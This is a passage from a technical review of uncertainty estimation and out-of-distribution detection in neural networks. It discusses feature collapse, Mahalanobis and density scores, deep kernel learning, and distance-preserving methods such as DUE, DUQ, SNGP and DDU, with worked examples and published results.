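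In the third case, the features contain a perfect signal, but the pseudo-inverse discards it. Adding 0.000001 to each variance before inverting would raise the distance to 80 but would leave the erased case at 0.50. This matters in practice because, according to *Igeood* (2022), the covariance matrix often lacks full rank and people then use the pseudo-inverse.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that real networks often compress such information without erasing it. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the features vary along each. In these directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum,

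Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance there.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier that used only the nine highest-variance directions of 512 reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all of them. With only the other 503, accuracy was 20.5%. But Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean detected SVHN as well with those 503 directions alone (AUROC 93.94) as with all 512 (93.92). With distances from class means instead, the 503 low-variance directions scored 94.05 and the top nine scored 88.09. Euclidean distance, which gives low-variance directions little weight, scored 89.33.

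So most of the signal on this pair was in directions hardly needed for classification. But rescaling can make detection worse if familiar images outside the training set vary more in those directions than the training images do.

A Gaussian process with one length scale does not rescale directions in this way. With ℓ = 1, the image at (0.5, 0.08) has a similarity of 0.88 to the class mean, and almost all of the drop from 1 comes from the first feature. Some kernels have a separate length scale for each feature, but fitting the training labels gives little reason to shorten the length scale of a feature that doesn't help predict them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which puts Gaussian processes on networks that approximate engineering simulations, warns that the uncertainty may not rise under every shift. It lists length scales, feature normalisation and distance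 preservation among the factors that matter.

### When the Gaussians fit badly

A score can also fail because the features do not have the distribution it assumes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet networks. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. In many of the networks, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

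In one such network, SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not. This also explains why plain black or single-colour images often wrongly pass as familiar under the Mahalanobis score, since they produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors.

Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. This improved detection for 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the average FPR95 over five datasets from 42.5% to 34.9%. The most striking case is a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5%, about what random scoring would give, to 44.5%. Dividing by length can't add information to z, so the features must already have contained the information needed for this improvement, even though the 95.5% figure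 alone might have suggested complete feature collapse.

Per-class Gaussians have similar problems, especially with little data. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) compared them with kernel estimates on a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes. Kernel estimates place a small bump of density on each training example, so they need no assumption about the shape of a class. Both methods worked with 2,000 examples, but with 200 the Gaussian scores became too rough to mark the uncertain region between the classes.

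Even with plenty of data, one mixture of Gaussians may not serve for both classification and density estimation. Mukhoti and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. The best classifier maximises log q(y | z), and the best density maximises log q(z). Fitting one Gaussian to the examples of each class maximises the sum of the two,

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z),

and the best compromise need not be best for either part. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if a mixture with one component per class does maximise both, it must be the one fitted in this way. The reverse is not guaranteed.

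Label noise is a simple example. Suppose two equally large clusters of features, one for class A and one for class B, have means of −4 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, and 4% of the labels in each are wrong. The examples labelled A then include a few from the B cluster, so their mean is −3.68 and their standard deviation is 1.86. The examples labelled B have a mean of 3.68 and the same standard deviation.

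The fitted mixture gives class A a probability of 0.9998 at −4, although only 96% of the labels there are A. At 0, midway between the clusters, the true density is less than a thousandth of the density at −4, but the fitted density is 29% of it. An unfamiliar image that landed in this gap would look fairly normal judged by the fitted density.

Fitting two Gaussians to the features without their labels would recover the clusters and correct the density, but it would make the class probabilities even more extreme. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore keep the softmax layer for class probabilities and aleatoric uncertainty, and use the mixture only for epistemic uncertainty.

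### Why deep kernel learning can favour merged features

The Mahalanobis and density scores usually come after training, so they don't influence the features. Deep kernel learning instead trains f and the Gaussian process together. It does so by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the process assigns to the training outputs before it has adjusted to them. For regression, its logarithm is

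log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

The first term is the complexity penalty, and the second measures how well the kernel fits the data. K depends on f, so training can increase the total by moving the features.

For two training points whose features have similarity k, with a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is (1.01)² − k². It falls from 1.0201 when the points are unrelated (k = 0) to 0.0201 when their features are identical (k = 1), so merging them improves the complexity term by 1.96 nats. Merging 100 unrelated points would improve it by 226 nats.

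Whether merging improves the total depends on the outputs, as the next table shows for two points. It leaves out the constant.

| Outputs | Similarity k | Complexity term | Data-fit term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.95 | −0.50 | 1.46 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 1.95 | −100 | −98.05 |

The objective favours merging points with equal outputs and strongly opposes merging points with different ones.

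Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the complexity penalty dominates in practice. Most Gaussian processes multiply the kernel by a signal variance σ_f², which training also adjusts. If K̂ and σ̂² are the kernel matrix and noise variance divided by σ_f², setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives

σ_f² = (1/N) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y.

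With this value, the data-fit term is exactly −N/2 for any kernel, so any difference in marginal likelihood between two fully trained models comes from the complexity term. Ober and colleagues conclude that the main way to improve this term is to make the training points as similar as possible.

They tested this on 200 points with one input and one output. Over five runs, the data-fit term settled near −100, as predicted. In the run they plotted, the correlations were close to 1 across the input range, and the fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. The same network fitted the data better when they trained it on squared error without a Gaussian process.

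Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, who had introduced the method in 2016, dispute the explanation. They point out that the best σ_f² itself depends on the kernel and the outputs. After substitution, the quantity that training minimises is

(N/2) log[(1/N) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y] + ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|,

and its first part still measures fit. They add that Ober and colleagues' argument would apply to almost any kernel. An ordinary Gaussian process could shrink the determinant by choosing an enormous length scale, yet in practice this does not happen.

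The two-point example supports this correction. With σ̂² = 0.01, merging the points lowers the expression from 0 to −2.65 if their outputs are equal, but raises it from 0 to 2.65 if their outputs are opposite. Fit therefore still matters, even though the data-fit term is −N/2 in all four cases.

But the correction doesn't remove the danger for deep kernels. A longer length scale makes all pairs of points more similar, including those with different outputs, whereas a deep network can selectively merge points whose outputs agree, which reduces the determinant without hurting the fit. Ober and colleagues say that this kind of overfitting is rarely a problem for kernels with only a few adjustable parameters.

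Their experiments on real data also show that predictions can get worse as the training objective improves. When they trained a deep kernel model to estimate people's ages from photographs, increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the objective from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the average log-likelihood of the test ages from −4.7 to −10.4. These log-likelihoods are averages over three runs and have large standard errors. Ober and colleagues suggest that the randomness of small batches normally protects deep kernel learning from overfitting. On the 200-point problem, sampling many sets of network weights instead of choosing one also removed the overfitting, but the network is then no longer deterministic.

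### From training points to unfamiliar inputs

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) connect the complexity penalty to feature collapse. They argue informally that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can place features anywhere and the learned noise variance goes to zero. Their argument treats the best σ_f² as fixed, so Wilson, Hu and colleagues' objection applies to it too. The conclusion still holds for merged points with exactly equal outputs, but real measurements rarely agree exactly, and the network's limited capacity also keeps the likelihood finite.

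The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the objective pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points. The proof doesn't establish this, because K contains only similarities between training points, so a house number outside the training set doesn't appear in the determinant. It's reasonable to suspect that a network that merges training images by discarding their differences will also discard some of what makes a house number unusual. But this is an inference, like the step from neural collapse to feature collapse, and only experiments can check it.

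A different training objective might reduce the pressure to collapse features. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) trains on predictions for held-out points and leaves out the noise variance, which heavily penalizes overconfident errors. If collapsed features give a held-out point a variance of 0.0001 and the prediction is wrong by 0.3, the squared error adds 450 nats to the loss. With a noise variance of 0.1, the same error would add only 0.45 nats. The paper calls this explanation for its good results speculative.

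### Random features and inducing points

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to N training examples requires inverting an N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ operations. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 10¹⁴ operations, so image classifiers use approximations. Two common approximations behave very differently far from the training data.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine waves. This turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with one weight per wave. As the training set grows, the data determine all of these weights, so the model's predictive uncertainty becomes low everywhere.

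A model with one weight, f(x) = wφ(x), is enough to show the effect. Suppose φ is 0.01 at every training point and 1 at a new input, w has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. After N examples, the variance at the new input is 1/(1 + 0.01N). This is 0.09 after 1,000 examples and 0.0001 after a million, even though none of them was near the new input. In an exact Gaussian process whose training points all lie at one location, with a similarity of 0.01 to the new input, the variance there would never fall below 0.9999.

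Inducing-point methods keep the original kernel but summarise the training set with a few artificial points, whose positions are learned during training. An input's similarity to these points still falls to zero as it moves far from all of them, so the variance returns to its prior value however many examples the model has seen.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two approximations on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP, which uses random features, was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 points, but with a million it was as confident there as on the training data. Their model, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), uses inducing points and remained uncertain in the gap with both amounts of data.

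This flaw may affect the size of the reported uncertainty more than the ranking of inputs. If more data shrink every variance by about the same factor, the order of the inputs and the AUROC barely change. The flaw does more harm when a method combines the variance with its class probabilities, because a tiny variance then has almost no effect on the result.

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian linear models on the last layer's features with models that linearise the whole network. The larger models use gradients with respect to every layer's weights, so in principle they can separate two inputs whose last-layer features coincide. Yet the last-layer models performed about as well on regression, classification and language tasks, which is evidence in favour of simple linear outputs.

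If last-layer collapse were the main obstacle on those tasks, the larger models should do better. But they could have missed the same inputs for another reason, so the result does not rule out collapse. In the paper's theory, which covers randomly initialised networks, the larger models have an advantage only when the number of training examples far exceeds the network's width. In the experiments, that advantage disappeared after training.

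### DUE and the missing comparison

DUE combines a Gaussian process with a feature extractor that approximately preserves distances. The extractor does this through residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and spectral normalisation. DUE passes the 640 features of a wide ResNet directly to the Gaussian process. On CIFAR-10, using 1,000 inducing points instead of ten did not improve accuracy. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary softmax network.

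Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint by training two kinds of deep kernel model on CIFAR-10 and measuring how well each detected SVHN images as unfamiliar. SV-DKL places its inducing points on a fixed grid, while GPDNN lets them move freely and, with the constraint added, is essentially DUE.

| Model | Feature extractor | Distance constraint | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
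| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | No | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | No | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.958 | 95.6% |

The two unconstrained models classified familiar images almost equally well, so accuracy did not reveal the failure. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the architecture changed too (VGG-19 has no residual connections). Isolating it would require a Gaussian process on an unconstrained wide ResNet, which the experiment did not include. In the same paper, a plain softmax layer on such a network reached 0.932, well above the 0.876 of the unconstrained GPDNN, so the architecture may account for much of the improvement.

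The 0.498 is also hard to interpret, because complete overlap between the two datasets' features and an output that assigned nearly the same uncertainty to every image would both produce a score of about 0.5. GPDNN scored 0.876, so a VGG-19 trained in a similar way can keep substantial information about unfamiliarity, though each model learned its own features.

Among the wide ResNets, DUE scored 0.958, above SNGP's 0.940 and slightly below the 0.967 of an ensemble of five softmax networks. DUE ranks images by the entropy of its averaged class probabilities, so on data with many ambiguous images it could fail to separate these from unfamiliar ones.

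DUE also did well on a medical regression task with about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program. The model had to predict how much each person would benefit from treatment and refer the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. Its error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred cases at random. An ensemble of five networks had an error of 0.76, compared with 1.14 when it referred cases at random.

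Later work has adopted the same remedy, including *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), which uses residual networks with spectral normalisation to prevent collapse in models with many outputs. The medical results support DUE as a complete model, but that comparison also lacked a version without the constraint.

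## Forcing features to keep distances between inputs

Because training for accuracy leaves a network free to merge different inputs, several methods, including DUE, constrain the feature extractor directly. They aim for the bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires that for all inputs x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′).

Here d measures the distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out exact collapse, because the features of two different inputs must be at least L₁ d(x, x′) apart. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so a little noise in a photograph can't move its features far.

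Neither bound is enough alone. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a constant function meets the upper bound for any L₂, even though it gives every input the same features. With only the lower bound, a new photograph of a cat could have features far from those of every cat in the training set and be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

Even together, the two bounds guarantee detection only if the unfamiliar input is far enough from the training images. Suppose a detector scores each input by its distance in feature space to the nearest training image. A familiar test image within a distance r of some training image scores at most L₂r. An unfamiliar image at least D from every training image scores at least L₁D. The bounds guarantee that the unfamiliar image scores higher only if D/r exceeds L₂/L₁, so the guarantee is useful only when the two constants are fairly close.

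### The worst-case argument

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a worst-case argument that a model needs to measure how far an input is from its training data. The training data provide no information about the true label probabilities outside the training domain, so Liu and colleagues treat prediction as a game against an opponent who sees the model's predicted probabilities and then chooses the true ones to maximize the loss.

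Take the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual label. If nature makes class k certain, the loss is

1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ².

The loss is largest when the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. With K classes, that probability is at most 1/K and the sum of the squared probabilities is at least 1/K, with equality only for a uniform prediction. The uniform prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss, 1 − 1/K. For ten classes this is 0.9, whereas a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a worst-case loss of 1.81. The uniform prediction also has the smallest worst-case cross-entropy, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes, compared with 4.6 nats for the other prediction.

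If π is the probability that x comes from the training domain, the best overall prediction is

p(y|x) = π p_in(y|x) + (1 − π)/K,

where p_in is what the model learned from its training data. A model that would give "truck" a probability of 0.95 on familiar data should lower it to 0.27 if π is 0.2 and there are ten classes.

The proof takes π and p_in as given and assumes that the training domain doesn't overlap with the rest of the input space. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) name two more assumptions: nature is adversarial outside the training domain, and all classes differ in meaning. They acknowledge that neither need hold in practice. For example, if a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives a picture of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, "truck" is a better answer than ten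 equal probabilities.

The argument shows that a cautious model must recognise when an input lies outside its training domain. Measuring distance from the training data is one way to do this, but a good density estimate could also supply the π that the formula requires, as could a classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a model must be able to judge distance is therefore less well supported than the result itself.

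The formal definition in the 2020 paper is also flawed. Under it, a model is distance-aware if its uncertainty depends monotonically on the average squared distance from the input to the training data. Suppose the training data form two tight, equally large clusters at −4 and 4. The average squared distance is 16 at the empty midpoint but 32 at the centre of either cluster, so the definition treats the midpoint as closer to the data than the cluster centres are. The 2022 version leaves out the square, which gives all three points the same average distance of 4. A Gaussian process with a short length scale is rightly uncertain in the gap, so it meets neither definition, even though Gaussian processes are Liu and colleagues' standard example. Distance to the nearest training points would express the idea better.

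### Centroids and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class. A learned matrix W_c converts the features into n numbers for class c, and the similarity to that class's centroid e_c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

With σ = 0.1, DUQ's value for images, the similarity is 0.61 if every coordinate differs from the class centroid's by 0.1, and 0.01 if every coordinate differs by 0.3. DUQ predicts the class with the highest similarity and uses that similarity as its confidence. Unlike softmax probabilities, the similarities can all be close to zero at once, which indicates that no class fits.

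Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each centroid is a slowly updated average of the W_c f(x) vectors of its class, which avoids the instability that had made earlier networks of this kind hard to train. To make the network respond to changes in its input, van Amersfoort and colleagues add the penalty

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient measures how quickly the summed similarities change as the input x changes. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients shorter than 1 as well as longer ones. A one-sided penalty, which discourages only gradients longer than 1, corresponds to the upper Lipschitz bound. In a test on two interlocking crescents of points, the model with the two-sided penalty was confident only near the data. With the one-sided penalty, or none, it was also confident in patches well outside the crescents.

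Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this "speculative", because the penalty does not constrain changes perpendicular to the gradient, so collapse should still be possible. In the two-feature toy problem, for example, if the summed similarities near a training point equal x₁ plus a constant, their gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1. The penalty is then zero even though the network does not use x₂. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so at each image there are 3,071 perpendicular directions that the penalty does not constrain.

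K_c reaches its maximum of 1 at the centroid, so its gradient there is zero, and the similarities to distant centroids are nearly flat there too. A training image exactly on its centroid therefore incurs the full penalty λ. This discourages the network from mapping all the training images of a class to one point, a collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect hurts detection on CIFAR-10. But keeping training images slightly off the centroid doesn't by itself keep unfamiliar images away from it.

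DUQ was tested on two pairs of datasets, using a network with three convolutional layers for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for each pair.

| Model | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.05 | 0.955 | not reported |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.927 |
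| Five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

On clothing, switching from softmax to centroids brought almost all the improvement. A weak penalty added 0.007, no more than the variation between runs, and a strong one lowered the score. On CIFAR-10, the centroids alone did worse than softmax. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

The best λ therefore depends on the task, and researchers can't select it by accuracy because accuracy tends to fall as λ grows. For clothing images, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ using a third dataset of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they chose the value whose uncertainty scores best separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar validation images, which requires no unfamiliar data.

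The penalty also slows training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with it and 27 seconds without it, compared with 105 seconds for five softmax networks. After training, DUQ is about four times faster than the five networks.

DUQ's advantage over softmax on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to a larger network. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained both methods with a wide ResNet, DUQ detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.7, compared with 94.4 for softmax entropy. DUQ did not converge when trained on CIFAR-100.

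### Bounds for residual blocks

Liu and colleagues constrain the layers instead of penalising the output. Their method applies to residual networks, in which each block computes h(x) = x + g(x), adding a learned change g to its own input. Suppose g is a-Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor a. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + a‖x − x′‖.

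Rearranging shows that the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − a. Applying the inequality to h(x) − h(x′) instead shows that the block multiplies them by at most 1 + a. After n blocks, the limits are (1 − a)ⁿ and (1 + a)ⁿ.

Limiting how much g can stretch distances to a factor a below 1 therefore also limits how much the whole block can shrink them. The block adds its input x to g(x), and g changes too little between inputs to cancel the difference in x. If a = 1, g(x) = −x is allowed, and the block outputs zero for every input. A plain layer without the added x can still be constant even if its stretch is limited.

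The limits become loose quickly as blocks accumulate. The table shows them for ten blocks.

| a | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

With a = 0.5, two inputs may end up a thousand times closer together or 58 times farther apart. The theorem guarantees that the nearest-neighbour detector above will detect an unfamiliar image only if that image is more than 59,049 times as far from the training data as a familiar one.

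Most networks presumably stay well inside these limits, but a simple function can reach both at once. In the two-feature problem, suppose every block uses g(x) = (0.5x₁, −0.5x₂). After ten blocks, the standard deviation of the first feature has grown from 1 to 58, while the distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1000) has shrunk from 1,000 to 0.98. A Euclidean distance would barely separate these two inputs, but the Mahalanobis distance between them would still be 1,000 standard deviations, because the second feature's standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor. The lower bound therefore preserves the information, but the output layer has to be able to use it.

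Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation to keep *a* small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, they estimate this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit *c*, multiply the matrix by *c* divided by the norm. A ReLU never increases distances, so if *g* consists of one such matrix and a ReLU, it stretches distances by at most *c*.

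The theorem requires the limit c to be below 1, but Liu and colleagues set it to 6 for their wide ResNet because tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. They suggest that the normalisation controls convolutions only imprecisely and that other parts of the network also rescale the layers. Mukhoti and colleagues set c to 3 for a ResNet-18. At these values, the theorem gives no positive lower bound. In 2022, Liu and colleagues described strict preservation of distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable", partly because most networks reduce the dimension of their input.

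Preserving distance also helps only if the distance is meaningful. Liu and colleagues want the input distance d to reflect meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in what they say. They argue that the upper bound makes features insensitive to meaningless pixel noise, while the lower bound keeps them sensitive to meaningful changes. But a bound on pixel distance applies equally to noise and to a meaningful change of the same size. Spectral normalisation limits Euclidean distances between arrays of numbers, so the argument works only where those distances follow meaning reasonably well.

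### Invertible networks

An invertible network rules out exact collapse by design. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried one as DUQ's feature extractor. It gave good uncertainty estimates on the two crescents, but on larger datasets they could not get both high accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. Such networks also need a lot of memory because they have no layers that reduce dimension. The researchers concluded that reducing the dimension is an important part of why ordinary classifiers work.

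Invertibility is also weaker than the bi-Lipschitz condition with a useful L₁. The function f(x) = (x₁, 0.000001x₂) is invertible, but it maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to points only 0.001 apart. Jacobsen and colleagues also showed with their composite images that an invertible network can keep every detail of the input in its full vector while its class scores don't depend on most of those details.

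### Testing the two parts of SNGP

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output built from random features. They also tested networks with only one of these parts, which makes their experiments more informative than DUE's comparison across architectures. They trained wide ResNets ten times each and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). A higher AUPR is better, but unlike AUROC, it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains.

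| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ten ordinary networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

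The two right-hand columns best support the theory. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, neither part helped by itself, but together they raised the AUPR by 0.041 on SVHN and 0.056 on CIFAR-10. We would expect this if good detection requires both features that keep distances and an output layer that measures them.

The ordinary network's AUPR of 0.781 on SVHN looks unusually low. If the SVHN images count as positives, random scoring would give 0.72, because the SVHN test set has about 26,000 images and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. In other studies, the same kind of network detected SVHN far better than chance. The choice of score may partly explain the difference. Liu and colleagues scored every model by its vacuity (K/α₀, with αₖ = 1 + exp(hₖ) for an output of hₖ before the softmax), and cross-entropy does not determine α₀. The large improvement in the first column is therefore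 weaker evidence than the smaller ones on the right.

SNGP's lead also depends on the measure. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged predictions. It reached an AUROC of 94.0 on SVHN, slightly below plain softmax's 94.4, and 91.1 on CIFAR-100, above softmax's 89.4.

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on language, using BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and detect requests that fit none of them. The AUROC was 0.897 for ordinary BERT, 0.941 with only the Gaussian process and 0.969 with spectral normalisation added. They normalised only one dense layer near the output, not the main layers, because they found that pretraining already preserved distances well and that further constraints could hurt. That layer has no residual connection, so the block theorem can't explain the gain from 0.941 to 0.969.

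### A density on constrained features

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and detects unfamiliar inputs by their density under these Gaussians. It uses softmax entropy only to judge whether a familiar input is ambiguous.

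DDU also changes parts of the network that discard information about the input. Where a standard ResNet reduces image size, the path that carries the input past a block keeps only the top-left value of each two-by-two patch, whereas DDU averages all four values. It replaces ReLU units with leaky ones, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

The next table shows the AUROC for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The second row comes from Mukhoti and colleagues' earlier preprint.

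| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Density without spectral normalisation | 96.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Density with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five softmax networks, entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matched five networks with roughly the compute of one. On SVHN, the density and spectral normalisation each contributed about half of its improvement over softmax entropy. On the two nearer datasets, the density brought most of the improvement, and spectral normalisation added less than half a point. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, spectral normalisation made no difference on SVHN (AUROC was 87.5 with and without it) but raised the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 78.1 to 83.1.

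The same density on VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached only 89.3 on SVHN, and spectral normalisation raised this to 89.6. The theory predicts this, because limiting how much a plain layer can stretch distances sets no lower bound on the distances between its outputs. The preprint suggests that residual connections may matter more than spectral normalisation. But VGG-16 was less accurate than the wide ResNet (93.6% compared with 96.0%), and its softmax entropy scored almost nine points lower at detecting SVHN. The two networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of residual connections.

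Results on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool a ResNet-50, were much lower. With a ResNet-50, DDU's AUROC was 59.4 in the preprint and 71.3 in the published version. The scores for an ensemble of three networks also rose, the better one from 55.5 to 62.4, but DDU beat the ensemble in both versions. The reported accuracies did not change between versions, so the evaluation probably did. Even at an AUROC of 71.3, DDU rates a random ImageNet-O image as more familiar than a random ImageNet image 29% of the time.

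### Ambiguous digits

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to test whether a score can distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. They used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits, drew labels for each blend from an ensemble's predictions, and removed images that did not resemble digits. They added 60,000 of these blends to the 60,000 original training images, so half of the images in the dataset were ambiguous to varying degrees.

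They trained three networks on it and tested how well each could detect pictures of clothing.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0 | 99.9 |

Softmax entropy was equally mediocre at separating clothing from digits in all three networks, because clothing and ambiguous digits both produced high values. The density separated the two almost perfectly in the constrained ResNet-18, so its features kept them apart.

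Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the poorer densities of the other two networks to feature collapse, but also note that densities can overlap for other reasons. At least part of LeNet's problem must lie in the density. LeNet's softmax entropy depends on the same features and separated the images better, so those features contained information that the fitted Gaussians did not capture. Jimenez and Katzfuss's success with an intermediate layer suggests that VGG-16 loses the difference only in its last layers. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation.

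If the density measures epistemic uncertainty, it should also rise as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 with 10% of the training data to −325 with all of it. On Dirty-MNIST, it rose from −270 trillion with 1% of the data to −1,279 with 10%. The −270 trillion figure probably results more from how the Gaussians were fitted than from the digits themselves. With 1% of the data, each class has about 120 images for 512 features, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix.

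Active learning gives a more practical test. A model starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly selects others for a person to label. It should avoid selecting ambiguous digits, because it learns little from their labels. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and had each method select five more at a time from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while a network that selected by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%.

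DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute DUQ's result to the shape of its similarity function. An ambiguous digit lies between two centroids, and because similarity falls off exponentially with distance, DUQ treats the digit as far from both and as unfamiliar as a picture of a shoe.

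## Where the distance guarantee fails in practical networks

The lower bound for residual blocks assumes that each block's output has as many values as its input. Image classifiers instead reduce the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to a few hundred features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that such a network cannot be bi-Lipschitz, however tightly spectral normalisation limits its layers. The proof undermines the justification for methods including DUE, which three of the five authors had helped to develop.

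### Fewer features than pixels

Suppose that f turns n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and satisfies both bounds for some positive L₁ and L₂. This leads to a contradiction:

1. By the lower bound, different inputs have different features. By the upper bound, f is continuous.
2. Adding n − m zeros to the end of each feature vector gives a map from n dimensions to n dimensions. It is still continuous and never merges two inputs.
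3. For any such map, a theorem by Brouwer called invariance of domain guarantees that a small n-dimensional ball around each output consists entirely of outputs.
4. But every output ends in a zero, and any such ball contains points that do not.

Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling are continuous, so they must break the lower bound by giving some pairs of different inputs exactly the same features. These inputs can be far apart, because by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem every sphere in the input space, whatever its radius, has two opposite points with identical features.

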